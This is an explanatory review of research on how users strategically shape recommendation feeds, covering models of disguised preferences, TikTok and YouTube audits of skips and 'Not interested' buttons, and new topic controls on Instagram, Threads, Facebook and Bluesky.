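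*Recommending to Strategic Users* (Haupt, Hadfield-Menell and Podimata, 2023) reports similar answers from TikTok users in a survey of 100 Americans on Amazon's marketplace for online tasks. Nearly 60 per cent said they took steps to influence their future feed. One watched videos from the "correct" categories to the end, even dull ones, and skipped everything from the "wrong" categories. About 30 per cent said they would watch different things if TikTok had a private mode that did not record their viewing. Some wanted to explore, while others wanted to watch things they liked without clogging their feed. The respondents were older than typical TikTok users, and people who do online tasks for money may think about algorithms more than most.

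How common strategic behaviour appears depends on what researchers count. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) asked 591 people about Netflix and TikTok. It counted a thumbs-up as strategic if the person gave it to get more of the same content, which includes honest feedback. For implicit signals, one answer that counted was scrolling past unwanted content faster than they otherwise would. This is closer to the strict sense of strategic behaviour, because people have to compare what they do with what they would have done anyway. Li and colleagues' participants who swiped past a video quickly so that the app would register it would fit this description. In a survey for *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (2025), 32 of 100 people had also used such tactics to influence other users' feeds.

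### When strategic behaviour helps the platform, and when it misleads it

In *User Strategization and Trustworthy Algorithms*, Cen, Ilyas and Mądry (2023) show that a platform can gain when users disguise their tastes. In their mathematical model, the platform first commits to an algorithm and a set of user types it can recognise. The user, who knows both, then chooses how to behave. The platform updates its belief about the user's type after each response, and a strategic user picks the behaviour that leads to the best feed in the long run.

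Their example is a film service that sorts users into three types: those who watch only horror, those who watch only comedy, and those who watch both. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the service has ten horror films and ten comedies, and that one user likes six of the horror films and three of the comedies. If the user clicks on everything they like, the service classifies them as watching both and recommends equal amounts of each. The user then likes 9 of the 20 films, or 45 per cent of what they see. If the user ignores the three comedies, the service recommends only horror, and the user likes 60 per cent of what they see.

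The service gains too, because it earns something from every click. Its three user types are too crude to describe this user, who compensates by imitating the type with the better feed. Cen and colleagues prove that strategic behaviour never lowers the platform's payoff when the algorithm stays fixed and the two sides have identical payoffs. The platform can also gain when their interests only partly overlap, as in this example, where the user cares about the film and the service cares only about the click.

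The interests of users and platforms can also conflict. *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users* (2025) models a person who clicks less when recommendations start to pull their opinions away from their original views. In its simulations, the platform does best when the person keeps clicking at a fixed rate and worst when they cut back. One such person may have little effect on the platform, however. When *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) simulated one strategic user alongside 99 who clicked on everything, the overall click rate hardly changed.

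Strategic behaviour can mislead a platform that later changes its algorithm. Suppose the film service plans to hide films it rates as toxic, and these are the six horror films the user likes and the seven comedies they dislike. The remaining seven films would be four horror films the user dislikes and three comedies they like. The service has recorded no clicks on any of these remaining films, so it predicts that the user will stop clicking and may drop the plan. But the user would switch to clicking on comedies, the service would recommend only comedies, and the user would like every one. A naive user would already have clicked on those comedies, and the service would have recorded it.

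This is an extreme case, but Cen and colleagues prove that the problem is general. A tiny change to the algorithm can make the platform's forecast badly wrong, even if the platform can model almost any behaviour. They also show that adding a new user type can lower the platform's payoff. The new type may match the user's disguise more closely but come with a feed the user dislikes, so the user has to distort their behaviour further or change tactics.

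These theorems show that such cases exist, but not how often they occur. The model also assumes that users know exactly how the algorithm works, which real users do not. The warning still matters when platforms test new designs. Cen and colleagues point out in the music-player paper that people may press "like" more often on a new feed because it is worse and they are trying to correct it. The platform could then wrongly conclude that people prefer the new feed.

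A platform could respond by using signals that users don't control deliberately, such as dwell time instead of likes. Once users find out, they may start to manage their dwell time too, and the platform will need another signal. Cen and colleagues recommend that platforms remove the reason for strategic behaviour instead. They call an algorithm trustworthy if users gain nothing by being strategic and naive users still receive some minimum benefit. The second condition is necessary because a feed of videos that everybody hates would meet the first. One of their proposals is to offer several algorithms, so that someone in the mood for comedy can choose a comedy feed without changing what the service infers about them the rest of the time.

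### Why users may exaggerate their differences

In Haupt, Hadfield-Menell and Podimata's model, strategic behaviour can hurt users even when the platform's goals are identical to theirs. The platform first shows a new user a variety of content, counts what they watch, and uses the counts to choose all later recommendations. It doesn't allow for the possibility that users are acting strategically.

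Their main example has a majority and a minority, defined only by taste. There are three kinds of video: one that only the majority likes, one that only the minority likes, and a mainstream kind that both like. The platform shows equal amounts of each during the trial period. It then recommends minority videos to anyone who has watched at least one of them or has watched nothing, and majority videos to everyone else.

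A minority user therefore takes a risk by watching mainstream videos. The trial period is short, so by chance they may not watch any minority videos during it. If they have watched a mainstream video in that time, the platform will place them in the majority and recommend videos they never like.

This can make it worth giving up videos one enjoys. Suppose that minority users like 90 per cent of both mainstream and minority videos, and that later recommendations matter twice as much as the trial period, as they do in Haupt and colleagues' example. If a user watches exactly what they like, the model gives a 74 per cent chance that they watch no minority videos during the trial and a 26 per cent chance that they watch at least one mainstream video. Multiplying the two gives a 19 per cent chance of being put in the wrong group, which the user can avoid entirely by skipping mainstream videos.

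| Minority user's behaviour | Payoff in trial period | Chance of right group | Expected later payoff | Total |
|--|--|--|--|--|
| Watches what they like | 0.60 | 81% | 1.45 | 2.05 |
| Skips all mainstream videos | 0.30 | 100% | 1.80 | 2.10 |

The user gives up half the enjoyment of the trial period to avoid being mistaken for someone else. Majority users don't face this choice, because watching mainstream videos helps the platform classify them correctly.

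Haupt and colleagues also conclude that minority users will watch every minority video, including the 10% they dislike, and so act more stereotypically than they are. This conclusion doesn't follow in their example, because a user who avoids mainstream videos is already certain to be placed in the right group. It would follow if the platform required users to watch at least one minority video as proof. The TikTok user who sat through dull videos from the "correct" categories behaved much like the minority users Haupt and colleagues describe.

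Exaggeration also harms other members of the group. If most minority users avoid mainstream videos, the platform learns that people who watch them belong to the majority. It is then more likely to mistake a minority user who watches one for a majority user. Haupt and colleagues prove that, with two groups, each member would do at least as well if everyone else in their group behaved naturally. But no one can make the others do so, and each person still has a reason to exaggerate.

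The model's mathematics doesn't involve social identity, so the minority could be fans of an obscure kind of music, but the survey suggests how identity could matter. When Haupt and colleagues asked people what they would watch to get more sport on TikTok, most chose videos about beard-cutting or weight loss. To get less make-up content, most chose American football or weightlifting. More than half of the explanations people gave relied on traditional ideas about gender. If people signal in this way, the system may learn that these interests go together, which would make it harder for a football fan who also likes make-up to get both.

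In the example, personalisation may not be worthwhile if it leads users to pretend. If the platform recommended mainstream videos to everyone, each user would like 90 per cent of them and nobody would have a reason to pretend. The minority would do as well as with perfect personalisation, while the majority would do slightly worse, since they like all of their own group's videos. This works only because everyone likes the mainstream almost as much as their favourite content, and a platform would have to know that in advance.

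Haupt and colleagues propose less drastic changes. A platform could give minority tastes extra weight when it is unsure about a new user, although it would then misjudge more users with majority tastes. It could begin with videos that reveal more about people's tastes, but these may be less enjoyable than the ones everybody likes. It could also promise to ignore mainstream viewing when it personalises a feed, so that minority users could watch popular videos without changing their recommendations. But the platform then couldn't distinguish someone who watched only mainstream videos from someone who watched nothing, and it would have less evidence of what either wants. The promise would also work only if users believed it.

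## Which signals change one person's feed, and for how long

Researchers outside the platforms have tested what skips and buttons do by running scripted accounts on TikTok and YouTube and by recording what volunteers see. In most of these tests, negative signals reduced unwanted content, by anywhere from about a tenth to nearly nine-tenths.

### Copies of a single account

*When 'For You' Isn't For You*, by Levi Kaplan and four colleagues at Northeastern University, is the most tightly controlled of the TikTok tests. It appeared in May 2026, but its data are from 17 March to 22 April 2025. The team automated the TikTok app on simulated Android phones. Earlier audits had mostly used the website, although about two-thirds of TikTok's traffic comes from mobile devices.

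Two people's feeds may respond differently to the same skip because of what each person watched before. To remove this difference, the team "cloned" accounts. It recorded the messages one account's app sent to TikTok while the account watched and skipped videos, then sent the same messages from new accounts to give them the same history. As a check, the team requested the next 200 videos for an original account and four clones without playing any of the videos, because playing or skipping one would have sent a new signal. The original and its clones received similar amounts of cooking content, and considerably more than three accounts with no history did.

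The main experiment covered cooking, fitness and sports betting, in three phases of 200 videos each. In the first phase, an account searched for its topic, watched 25 of the results and then scrolled through 200 videos in its main feed. It watched every video on the topic to the end and skipped the others within two seconds. A baseline account skipped everything.

| Topic | On-topic videos, account that watched the topic | On-topic videos, baseline account |
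|--|--|--|
| Cooking | 44.5% | 8.5% |
| Sports betting | 44.5% | 1.5% |
| Fitness | 38% | 1.5% |

TikTok therefore picks up a new interest quickly, though more than half of each feed was still about other things.

*AutoLike* (Le, Elmalaki and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that learns to steer a TikTok feed towards a chosen topic and mood. It tries actions such as liking and skipping, scores the next video after each one for how well it matches, and learns over time which actions bring the feed closer. In one experiment, the program got TikTok to show twice as much negative mental-health content as in a controlled comparison. Because the program combined several actions, the result doesn't show the effect of liking alone.

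### Skipping compared with "Not Interested"

The second phase of the Northeastern experiment tested ways to remove an account's topic from its feed. A preliminary test on cooking used three pairs of clones, and each pair received 400 videos in total.

| What the pair did | Cooking videos out of 400 | Share |
|--|--|--|
| Kept watching cooking videos | 122 | 30.5% |
| Skipped every video | 64 | 16% |
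| Pressed "Not Interested" on cooking videos | 19 | 4.75% |

Skipping roughly halved the amount of cooking content in the feed. Pressing the button cut it by 84 per cent, to a level the team could not distinguish from that of accounts with no interest in cooking.

The pair that kept watching also saw less cooking than the 44.5 per cent seen in the first phase, perhaps because the clones did not copy the original search. Without this pair for comparison, skipping would have seemed to cause the whole fall from 44.5 to 16 per cent.

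The scripted accounts that used the "Not Interested" button pressed it after watching each cooking video, so the press outweighed the watching. Pressing it straight away might work even better, but the team didn't test that. The accounts that skipped cooking videos also skipped everything else, so they gave TikTok no other interest to serve. A real user who skips cooking and watches football might lose the cooking videos faster.

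The team then ran the second phase five times for each topic. Both signals made the topic appear less often. "Not Interested" left significantly fewer on-topic videos than skipping in three of the five cooking runs, three of the five fitness runs and four of the five betting runs. In the other five runs, skipping did about as well. The button is usually the better choice, but users may not find it because TikTok puts it in the "Share" menu or behind a long press on the video.

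### What happens when the user starts watching again

In the third phase, half the accounts stopped signalling disinterest and resumed watching videos on the topic, while the others continued as before. The team counted a relapse when an account that had resumed watching received significantly more on-topic videos than its partner, which had not.

| Topic | Relapses after skipping | Relapses after "Not Interested" |
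|--|--|--|
| Cooking | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Fitness | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Sports betting | 2 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| All topics | 11 of 15 | 5 of 15 |

Under this definition, an account can relapse without the topic returning to its original level. The definition also misses small increases because it requires 99 per cent confidence. For example, if the account that kept skipping saw 10 cooking videos in 200, its partner would have to see about 25 to count as relapsed. Some accounts with no recorded relapse may therefore have seen the topic return modestly.

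Relapse is not always a failure, because someone who starts watching cooking videos again may want them back. The system cannot easily distinguish this from a lapse, as in the toy example of football clips. Relapse is more worrying for someone trying to stop gambling, since one careless evening could bring back the gambling videos they had worked to remove.

Accounts relapsed less often after using the button than after skipping, possibly because TikTok keeps a press on record and gives it weight for longer than a skip. Or the button may have left so few videos on the topic that the accounts had little chance to show renewed interest. At the rates in the preliminary test, an account that had been skipping would be shown about 32 cooking videos in the next 200, and one that had used the button about 10. Researchers could distinguish between these explanations by making both kinds of account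 watch the same number of cooking videos, perhaps through search, and then comparing their feeds.

Betting relapsed least, and its rarity on TikTok doesn't seem to explain this, because fitness was just as rare in the baseline feed yet relapsed in four of five runs after skipping. The difference may be due to chance, since each topic had only five runs. All the runs on a topic used copies of one original account, and each relapse test compared one account with one other, so a quirk of a single feed could affect the result.

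The team used ChatGPT to judge from each video's text whether it was on topic. In a check against human judges, ChatGPT missed about a fifth of the cooking videos and rarely labelled other videos as cooking, so the feeds probably contained more cooking than the figures show.

The experiment measured persistence by the number of videos. The second and third phases of each run took place on the same day, so a relapse came within hours of the last skip or press. It is unknown whether the signals would still have affected the TikTok feed a month later if the accounts had stayed away from the topic.

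### Which TikTok results have held up

Before this experiment, the best-known ranking of TikTok signals came from Boeker and Urman (2022). They ran pairs of scripted accounts on the website and concluded that following a creator influenced the feed most, while watching a video for longer had about as much influence as liking it. Mosnar and colleagues tried to reproduce this audit more than three and a half years after its data were collected, along with a later audit by Vombatkere and colleagues. The published code for the first was incomplete, and the link to the code for the second no longer worked. Rebuilding the tests and rerunning them in January and February 2025 took nine person-months of work.

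| Finding | Earlier audits | 2025 attempt |
|--|--|--|
| Strongest action | Following | Watching |
| Effect of watching beyond 75% of a video | Little extra | Strong when accounts watched four times over |
| Average similarity between feeds of accounts that behaved alike | 35% | 10% |
| Videos matching the account's interests | 30–50% | About 36% |

Only the last of these findings clearly held up. In the new test, watching less than a whole video had little effect, and watching it twice had only slightly more effect than watching it once.

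TikTok may have changed its algorithm, but the earlier method may also have understated the effect of watching. Mosnar and colleagues found that in some of the earlier tests, accounts watched videos of interest for a smaller proportion of their length than other videos, and so signalled more interest in the other videos.

Likes and follows may also have failed to register in the new test. After it ended, the team used European data protection law to request the data TikTok held on the accounts. The watch histories matched the scripts almost exactly, but for most accounts the likes and follows were missing. They were also missing for ordinary accounts that used only the website, while likes and follows made in the app appeared as expected. If TikTok never passed these actions to the recommender, their weak effect in the test is not evidence of how much they count in the app.

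One result doesn't fit neatly with the explanation that the likes never registered. In accounts that liked videos on chosen subjects, the share of such videos fell over about the first 1,000 videos seen, then rose above the share in accounts that only watched them for longer. Mosnar and colleagues suggest that TikTok first explores after a like and later settles on the user's interests, but if the likes didn't register, something else must have caused the rise.

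The evidence that watching counts most is thin. When accounts watched certain videos for longer, the similarity between their feeds and those of the control accounts fell by only one to two percentage points. Another measure, which assumes that a personalised feed shows less popular videos, suggested that liking and following count more. Among accounts that acted on random videos, average video popularity fell by 67 per cent for those that liked or followed, compared with 18 per cent for their controls. For those that watched longer, it fell by 2 per cent, compared with 38 per cent for their controls. Watching is the signal that reliably reaches TikTok from both the website and the app, but the audits don't show whether it outweighs a like made in the app.

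### Mozilla's dummy button

The largest test with real people was a Mozilla experiment on YouTube, reported in *Does This Button Work?* (Ricks and McCrosky, 2022). The 22,722 volunteers installed a browser extension, which for most of them added a "Stop Recommending" button to YouTube's videos and recommendations.

The extension randomly assigned each volunteer to one of six groups. Four groups had an extra button that sent YouTube a signal, different for each group: a dislike, "Not interested", "Don't recommend channel" or a request to remove the video from the watch history. The fifth group had a button that did nothing, for comparison, and the sixth had no extra button.

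Mozilla's *Quantitative study* measured the results using data from 2 December 2021 to 26 June 2022. A recommendation counted as bad if it resembled a video the volunteer had already rejected. Research assistants compared about 44,000 pairs of videos, and a machine-learning model trained to judge similarity compared the rest of the 163 million.

According to Mozilla, the most effective control, "Don't recommend channel", prevented 43 per cent of bad recommendations. Removing a video from the watch history prevented 29 per cent, a dislike 12 per cent and "Not interested" 11 per cent. For every 100 bad recommendations shown to people with the dummy button, people whose button sent "Not interested" would have received about 89.

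YouTube objected that Mozilla had tested its controls for something they aren't meant to do. A spokesperson, Elena Hernandez, told Android Central that users can block a video or a channel, but that the controls "do not filter out entire topics or viewpoints", because doing so could create echo chambers. The company also said that Mozilla had ignored how its systems work (Tubefilter, 2022). Tubefilter adds that the participants had chosen to install the extension and so may not represent YouTube's users, and that Mozilla's browser competes with Google's.

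The objection is fair for "Don't recommend channel", whose name refers only to removing one channel. It is less convincing for "Not interested", since a user who presses it on a video can reasonably expect fewer similar videos. Mozilla concedes that one press need not suppress a whole subject, and that what a person watches later may justify showing similar videos again. Assigning volunteers to groups at random keeps the comparison between buttons valid, because volunteers in every group could change their minds, but it doesn't show that every similar video was unwanted.

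### Scripted accounts press the same buttons

In August 2022, two months after Mozilla stopped collecting data, Liu, Wu and Resnick at the University of Michigan tested YouTube's controls with scripted accounts and got a very different result. In their study, *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos* (2023), each account watched 40 videos on one of four topics: the alt-right, criticism of religion by atheists, the American political left or the American political right. Each account then repeated a single method of removing the topic up to 40 times. Before and after these attempts, the researchers examined the top ten recommendations on the account's homepage and the top ten beside a playing video.

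| Control | Bad recommendations prevented, Mozilla | Fall in on-topic homepage videos, Liu and colleagues |
|--|--|--|
| "Not interested" | 11% | 88% |
| Removing videos from history | 29% | 77% |
| "Don't recommend channel" | 43% | 49% |
| Disliking | 12% | 45% for videos already watched, 30% for new recommendations |

Accounts that only refreshed the homepage saw about a third more of their topic by the end, so a general decline does not explain the reductions from the controls. Watching politically neutral news instead reduced the topic by 38 per cent, but this takes far longer than pressing a button. Each percentage is an average over four topics, with five accounts per method and topic, so small differences between methods may be due to chance. Only "Not interested" and "Don't recommend channel" produced a significant reduction for all four topics.

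After accounts used "Don't recommend channel", almost none of the remaining on-topic videos came from the channels they had blocked, but videos from similar channels still appeared. "Not interested" also reduced videos from channels on which the accounts had never pressed it. Pressing it repeatedly came close to filtering the topic out of the homepage, though YouTube may not have designed its controls to do this.

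### Why one button scored 11 per cent and 88 per cent

Repetition probably explains much of the gap. The 6,147 Mozilla volunteers who rejected at least one video averaged about five rejections each, over as much as seven months and often on unrelated subjects. A scripted account could press "Not interested" up to 40 times in succession on a single topic. One press is weak evidence of whether the user dislikes the subject, the presenter or that particular video, but dozens of presses on the same topic make the subject the most likely reason. "Don't recommend channel" requires no such inference, which may be why it scored about the same in both studies.

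The studies also looked at different parts of YouTube. Liu and colleagues found no significant effect from any control on the pages where a video was playing. Recommendations there depend heavily on the current video, so a user who opens a political video will probably see more politics beside it, whichever controls they have tried. Mozilla recorded recommendations both on the homepage and beside videos. If many of the recommendations in its average came from beside videos, a strong effect on the homepage could look small.

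The two studies also defined unwanted content differently. The Michigan team labelled whole channels by topic, while Mozilla asked whether two videos were alike. Thoughtworks, a technology consultancy that published an account of Mozilla's method, gives the example of two videos about different games, which may seem alike to someone with no interest in gaming. A keen player who rejected one might be happy to see the other, yet Mozilla's measure could count recommending it as a failure.

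Finally, a Mozilla volunteer could reject a video about a celebrity in the morning and watch another about the same celebrity in the evening, which would weaken the signal, as the TikTok relapses suggest. The scripted accounts watched nothing while they used "Not interested". Mozilla's lower figure is therefore a better guide to what an occasional press achieves in ordinary use, and the Michigan figure is a better guide to what a determined user could achieve on the homepage.

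A survey by the Michigan team fits this reading. About 44 per cent of American adults who use YouTube did not know that "Not interested" existed. People who had used the controls against unwanted recommendations rated "Don't recommend channel" the most effective, at 4.1 out of 5, and gave "Not interested" 3.4. The team points out that this ranking contradicts its own test, but the ranking agrees with Mozilla's experiment, where "Don't recommend channel" also did best in ordinary use.

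Both results are hard to apply to TikTok, because it shows one video at a time and can record how long the user stays on each. YouTube's homepage shows a grid, so a user who ignores a video there may not have noticed it. Skipping is therefore a clearer signal on TikTok, and YouTube users depend more on the buttons.

### What real people's histories add

Scripted accounts omit much of what ordinary users do. In the Northeastern experiment, they followed one topic, never liked or shared anything, and responded to the topic more consistently than most people could. They watched every chosen video to the end, whereas Zannettou and colleagues, as summarised by Mosnar and colleagues, found that TikTok users leave most videos unfinished. Platforms may also recognise the scripts. TikTok banned five of Mosnar's accounts towards the end of the audit and another fifteen after it finished, and it may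 have treated suspected bots differently before banning them.

Data donation avoids these problems by using the records of real people. In *Counting How the Seconds Count*, Masood, Kannan and colleagues (2026) collected the viewing histories of 100 TikTok users, most of them under 35. To measure how much two videos differed in content, they used an AI model to turn each video's picture and sound into a list of 100 numbers. They examined more than 83,000 likes and 40,000 shares to see whether the videos that followed were closer in content to the one the user had just liked or shared.

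The 10, 50 or 100 videos after a like were on average slightly less similar to the liked video than the same number before it. Shares showed the same pattern. Masood and colleagues conclude that likes and shares change later recommendations very little.

The data don't fully support that conclusion. People often like a video after seeing several of the same kind, and such a run would usually end whether or not they pressed anything. A like could make the run last longer, and the later videos would still be less similar than the earlier ones. Testing this requires knowing what TikTok would have shown the same person without the like, which researchers can learn from cloned accounts. TikTok's website also loads videos in batches of about 5 to 11, so it may have chosen some of the next ten before the user pressed "like". The study is evidence against the belief that a like immediately fills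 the feed with similar videos. It can't rule out an effect that builds up over days, since participants watched about 330 videos a day and the comparison stopped after 100.

The histories also show that users can be misled when they compare their own feeds before and after an action. Masood and colleagues sorted the videos into 100 groups by content. On a typical day, people spent about half their viewing time on just five groups, but around four of those five changed from one day to the next. A topic may therefore fade the day after someone skips it even if the skipping had no effect, and its return a week later may not mean that an effect wore off. A real reduction can also be easy to miss. In the Northeastern test, cooking videos still made up 4.75 per cent of the feed after "Not Interested" was used. Someone watching 330 videos a day would still see about 16 of them at that rate, which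 may help explain why Milton's participants thought such buttons did nothing.

### How long a signal lasts

Little of this evidence covers more than a few days. The Michigan study collected its accounts' final recommendations right after the last button press. Mozilla followed people for months, but its headline percentages combine recommendations made soon after a press with those made much later, so they don't show whether the effect faded.

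Mozilla published one volunteer's timeline. On 8 December 2021, this person saw a video about what eating cookie dough for lunch did to a grandmother's bones, and removed it from their watch history. YouTube was still recommending similar medical stories three months later. There is no way to tell how many it would have recommended without the removal, or whether the volunteer had watched others in the meantime. Nearly all the titles follow one formula, which suggests that many came from the same channel. If so, "Don't recommend channel" would probably have worked better.

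## Settings and written requests as an alternative to behaviour

The Mozilla volunteer who removed the cookie-dough video could not tell YouTube whether the problem was the channel, the subject or just that video. Since late 2025, several platforms have let users name the topic they object to, from a list or in their own words.

A stated request is less ambiguous than a skip. Someone who has been reading about an illness out of fear can ask to see less of it, a wish the platform couldn't infer from what they view. But the platform still decides which posts belong to the topic and how much weight to give the request relative to what the person views afterwards.

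### What users can ask for

Instagram's Your Algorithm shows users an AI-generated summary of the topics Instagram has inferred for their recommendations. Users can add topics, remove them or ask for less of them. Social Media Today reports that Instagram first tested the feature on Reels, its video feed, in October 2025. Since June 2026, a single change has applied to the main feed, Reels and the Explore page, according to Instagram's *Introducing a new way to see and control your algorithm*.

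So far the tool covers only topics, though Instagram plans to add moods and types of content, according to EMARKETER's *Instagram’s Your Algorithm gives users more feed control, raising stakes for advertisers*. Engadget's *Instagram wants you to personalize your Reels algorithm for 2026* reports that a request for fewer "ads" produced an error message. The tool also can't show users more posts from accounts they follow, as Bell notes in *You can personalize your Instagram algorithm now* (2026). People who want those posts have to switch to a separate chronological feed, which Meta's *User Control* lists among its other settings.

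On Threads, Meta's text-based network, a user can adjust their feed for three days by writing a public post that begins "Dear Algo" and says what they want to see more or less of, according to Meta's *Control Your Threads Feed With New Dear Algo Feature* (2026). Anyone who reposts the request applies it to their own feed. Meta's *New Features to Celebrate 500 Million Monthly Users on Threads* (2026) describes a later feature, Your Algo, which takes private requests that last one, three or seven days.

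Connor Hayes, the head of Threads, says in Technology Magazine's *How Meta's Dear Algo Makes 'Your Algorithm Work For You'* that Threads rejects a request for more of a topic if it doesn't allow or recommend that content, or has too few posts about it. Posts that appear because of a request carry a note explaining why. Users can therefore see that a request for more has worked, but a request for less produces no posts that could carry a note.

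Facebook began accepting plain-language instructions about recommendations on 13 October 2026. Users can describe what they like in a chatbot prompt. After they press "Interested" or "Not interested", Facebook may also ask what they liked or disliked about the post, as Hutchinson describes in *Facebook adds plain language algorithm controls* (2026). Recommendations can change within the same session, but Meta combines the instructions with its existing signals, according to Trattner.

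TikTok has sliders for broad subjects such as sport, food and current affairs. Its keyword filter uses AI to catch related words, so filtering out "remodeling" also filters out "renovation", according to *Social media's next evolution*, reprinted from TechCrunch by Ammon News. The sliders make a subject appear more or less often, but TikTok says they don't eliminate it. Like Instagram's topic list, they are settings that the user adjusts, and they don't expire after a fixed period as a Threads request does.

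A reset discards past inferences, good and bad, instead of correcting one of them. Meta's *Reshape Your Instagram With a Recommendations Reset* (2024) announced a test in which users could clear their recommendations across Explore, Reels and the main feed. Instagram then starts to personalise again from whatever the user interacts with, according to Meta's explanation, quoted by 9to5Mac. According to Webwise's *How to reset your algorithm*, TikTok's version begins with popular videos and learns from the user's reactions to them, while YouTube users can delete their watch and search history. Someone who returns to the same habits after a reset will probably end up with much the same feed.

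All these controls change one person's feed, but they don't let users influence what the shared model learns from everyone else or how heavily the ranking weights a like or a minute of viewing.

### Asking for less, then watching one

Suppose a user asks to see less football for the next three days, then watches a football clip to the end that evening. What happens next depends on where the platform stores the request, as the toy model from the first section shows. In that model, the system's estimate of the user's interest starts at 0.50, and each watched clip moves it a tenth of the way towards 1. All the numbers are invented.

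| How the platform applies the request | Strength of football in the feed after the request | After one watched clip | After three days |
|--|--|--|--|
| Lowers the estimate itself to 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Keeps the estimate but shows football at a fifth of its strength | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.55 |
| Keeps the estimate but blocks football | 0 | 0 | 0.55 |

If the request changes only the estimate, it does not expire, but ordinary viewing gradually reverses it. One clip undoes nearly a quarter of the reduction, and five would bring the estimate back to 0.47. If the platform keeps the request separate, the clip has little effect for three days, but then football returns slightly stronger than before. With a complete block, the user would have had to find the clip through search and would have had no football to skip, so the clip would have been the only new evidence the system received.

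A platform could avoid this rebound by ignoring football viewing while the request is in force, or by lowering the estimate as well as applying the block.

The companies have disclosed only parts of their designs. Because Facebook weighs instructions alongside behaviour, later viewing could weaken the effect of a user's instructions. On Threads, Hayes says that if users ask for more of a topic and engage with many of the resulting posts, the main algorithm should learn to keep showing them after the three days. If viewing posts on a topic has the same effect during a request for less of it, the topic could return when the request expires. PPC Land's *Meta lets Threads users boss the algorithm around for three days* points out that the requests, which are public posts, could also inform Meta's picture of a user's interests beyond that period.

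### How long a removal should hold

Trattner, who studies news recommenders, argues that an explicit pause or removal should last for its stated term unless the user deliberately changes it. If someone pauses a topic for a month and reads one related article in the first week, the pause should continue. If the platform treats the instruction as just another signal, the user cannot tell when it will stop working.

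A person who pauses recommended disaster videos may still want to follow a local newspaper and find its disaster coverage through search. Trattner therefore wants platforms to let users suspend one inferred interest while keeping the rest, and to explain what they will recommend instead.

Trattner accepts that later behaviour can change the effect of a softer request such as "show less" if the platform makes clear what the request means. The phrase specifies neither an amount nor an end date. Someone who is tired of football in March may want to watch the World Cup in June, and people often forget about settings they changed months ago. If the system ignored everything they watched afterwards, an old request would keep shaping a feed that no longer suited them.

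Strict removals also make classification errors more harmful. After the Engadget reporter added "snowboarding" as an interest, the first clip with that label was of freestyle skiing. If a user had removed snowboarding instead, the same error would have hidden a skiing video, and the user would have had no way to notice. Platforms could reduce this problem by showing users how they interpreted a request and letting users correct the interpretation, as Trattner recommends.

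An end date and a visible list of active removals would answer most of the objections to strict removals. But an end date is dangerous for someone trying to stop gambling, so users also need the option to exclude a topic until they choose to bring it back.

### What people do with better controls

Researchers have built their own controls to see how people use them. *Pilot* (Goyal, Choi and Chandrasekharan, 2026) describes a tool for Bluesky, a social network that lets outsiders build feeds from its posts. The tool ranks posts by how recent they are and by weights the user sets, and does not infer a profile from ordinary browsing. A weight of +2 on a subject moves posts about it up without removing anything else.

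In the first study, seven people each spent about an hour building feeds. They used filters when they were certain and weights otherwise. One liked filters because their effect was "binary", while another avoided them for fear of missing something. People usually added an exclusion just after an unwanted post appeared. Some could describe what they wanted in a sentence but couldn't find a keyword for it, so the team added written requests. A language model turns these requests into rules for the user to review.

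Ten people then compared three versions of the tool, from simple buttons on each post to a full set of filters, weights, explanations and history. All three used the same ranking method and sources of posts. Seven participants found that the system had misinterpreted why they reacted to a post. Several people found a simpler version more demanding than one with more controls. Participants' trust depended more on whether they could see a request take effect and could correct mistakes than on how much they could express.

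Goyal and colleagues also warn of "preference debt". Quick reactions leave stored rules that later combine in unwanted ways, and the user has to clean them up. This supports the case for letting mild preferences fade. But the samples were tiny, and Pilot follows its users' rules exactly, so the studies can't show what happens when a commercial recommender weighs those rules against what users watch.

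In *Compass*, Barua, Wang and Zhang (2026) present a browser extension for YouTube Shorts that lets people state what they want to see more of or avoid, and asks short questions as they watch to refine those preferences. For example, if someone watches several video-game clips and then dislikes one, it may suggest avoiding video games. The extension inserts and removes videos directly. It also simulates viewing behaviour that fits the stated preferences, automating the deliberate watching and skipping that some users do by hand.

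Fifteen people took part in a ten-day trial. Some used Compass, and the others used a version in which they had to update their preferences and start the simulated viewing themselves.

| Measure | Compass | Comparison version |
|--|--|--|
| Videos that users wanted to see | 49.3% | 20.3% |
| Watch time spent on those videos | 58.7% | 21.0% |
| Changes to preferences, per person | 11.50 | 0.14 |

An average of 0.14 means the whole comparison group made about one change in ten days. They also started the simulated viewing fewer than twice each, although their feeds matched their preferences less well. People seem to forget about controls that don't prompt them, even when they have joined a study of those controls. Both groups found their version about equally easy to use.

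Barua and colleagues attribute the better feeds largely to the automatic simulation. But the Compass extension also added and removed videos itself, so the result doesn't show how much YouTube's recommender had learned or whether the improvement would last without the extension. Even with its constant help, about half the videos didn't match what users had said they wanted.

### Feeds built by other users

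Bluesky users can also choose a feed that someone else has built. For *Middleware for Feed Recommendation in Practice*, Zhou, Wang and Zhang (2026) interviewed 24 feed creators and two developers of feed-building tools, and analysed 88,302 feeds. Some creators mainly want to provide a useful service. One of them runs a political feed and rarely works on it. Others are building a community around their feed, such as the creator of a science feed that has a team of moderators for different fields.

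Bluesky has over 45 million users and more than 100,000 custom feeds. Most of these feeds select posts by keyword, according to earlier research that Zhou and colleagues cite. A feed that relies only on keywords doesn't learn from its readers, so someone can linger over an infuriating post without being shown more like it. But the feed isn't personalised, and readers have to find another if it stops suiting them.

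People who create custom feeds on Bluesky have trouble improving them. They receive little feedback and lack Bluesky's detailed records of user behaviour, and few have the skills to build anything more complex than the common tools allow. Most are unpaid hobbyists, and some pay for servers. A custom feed therefore moves control from the platform to its creator, usually a volunteer, who may know the subject well but has less evidence of what readers want.

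### Whether the platform controls work

No independent audit of the 2025 and 2026 controls on Instagram, Threads or Facebook appears to have been published, and Trattner was still calling for such tests in November 2026. The Engadget reporter was surprised by how quickly Reels responded to the new interest in snowboarding, but a single clip with no comparison account is weak evidence. User satisfaction would not show that the controls work either, because people have also been pleased with placebo controls.

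The cloned accounts from the Northeastern study of TikTok would suit such a test. Researchers could have half of a set of clones request less of a topic for seven days. Some accounts in each half would then watch one video on that topic. Counting on-topic videos during the week and for some weeks afterwards would show whether the request worked, whether watching one video weakened it, and whether the topic rebounded when the request ended.

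### What European law requires

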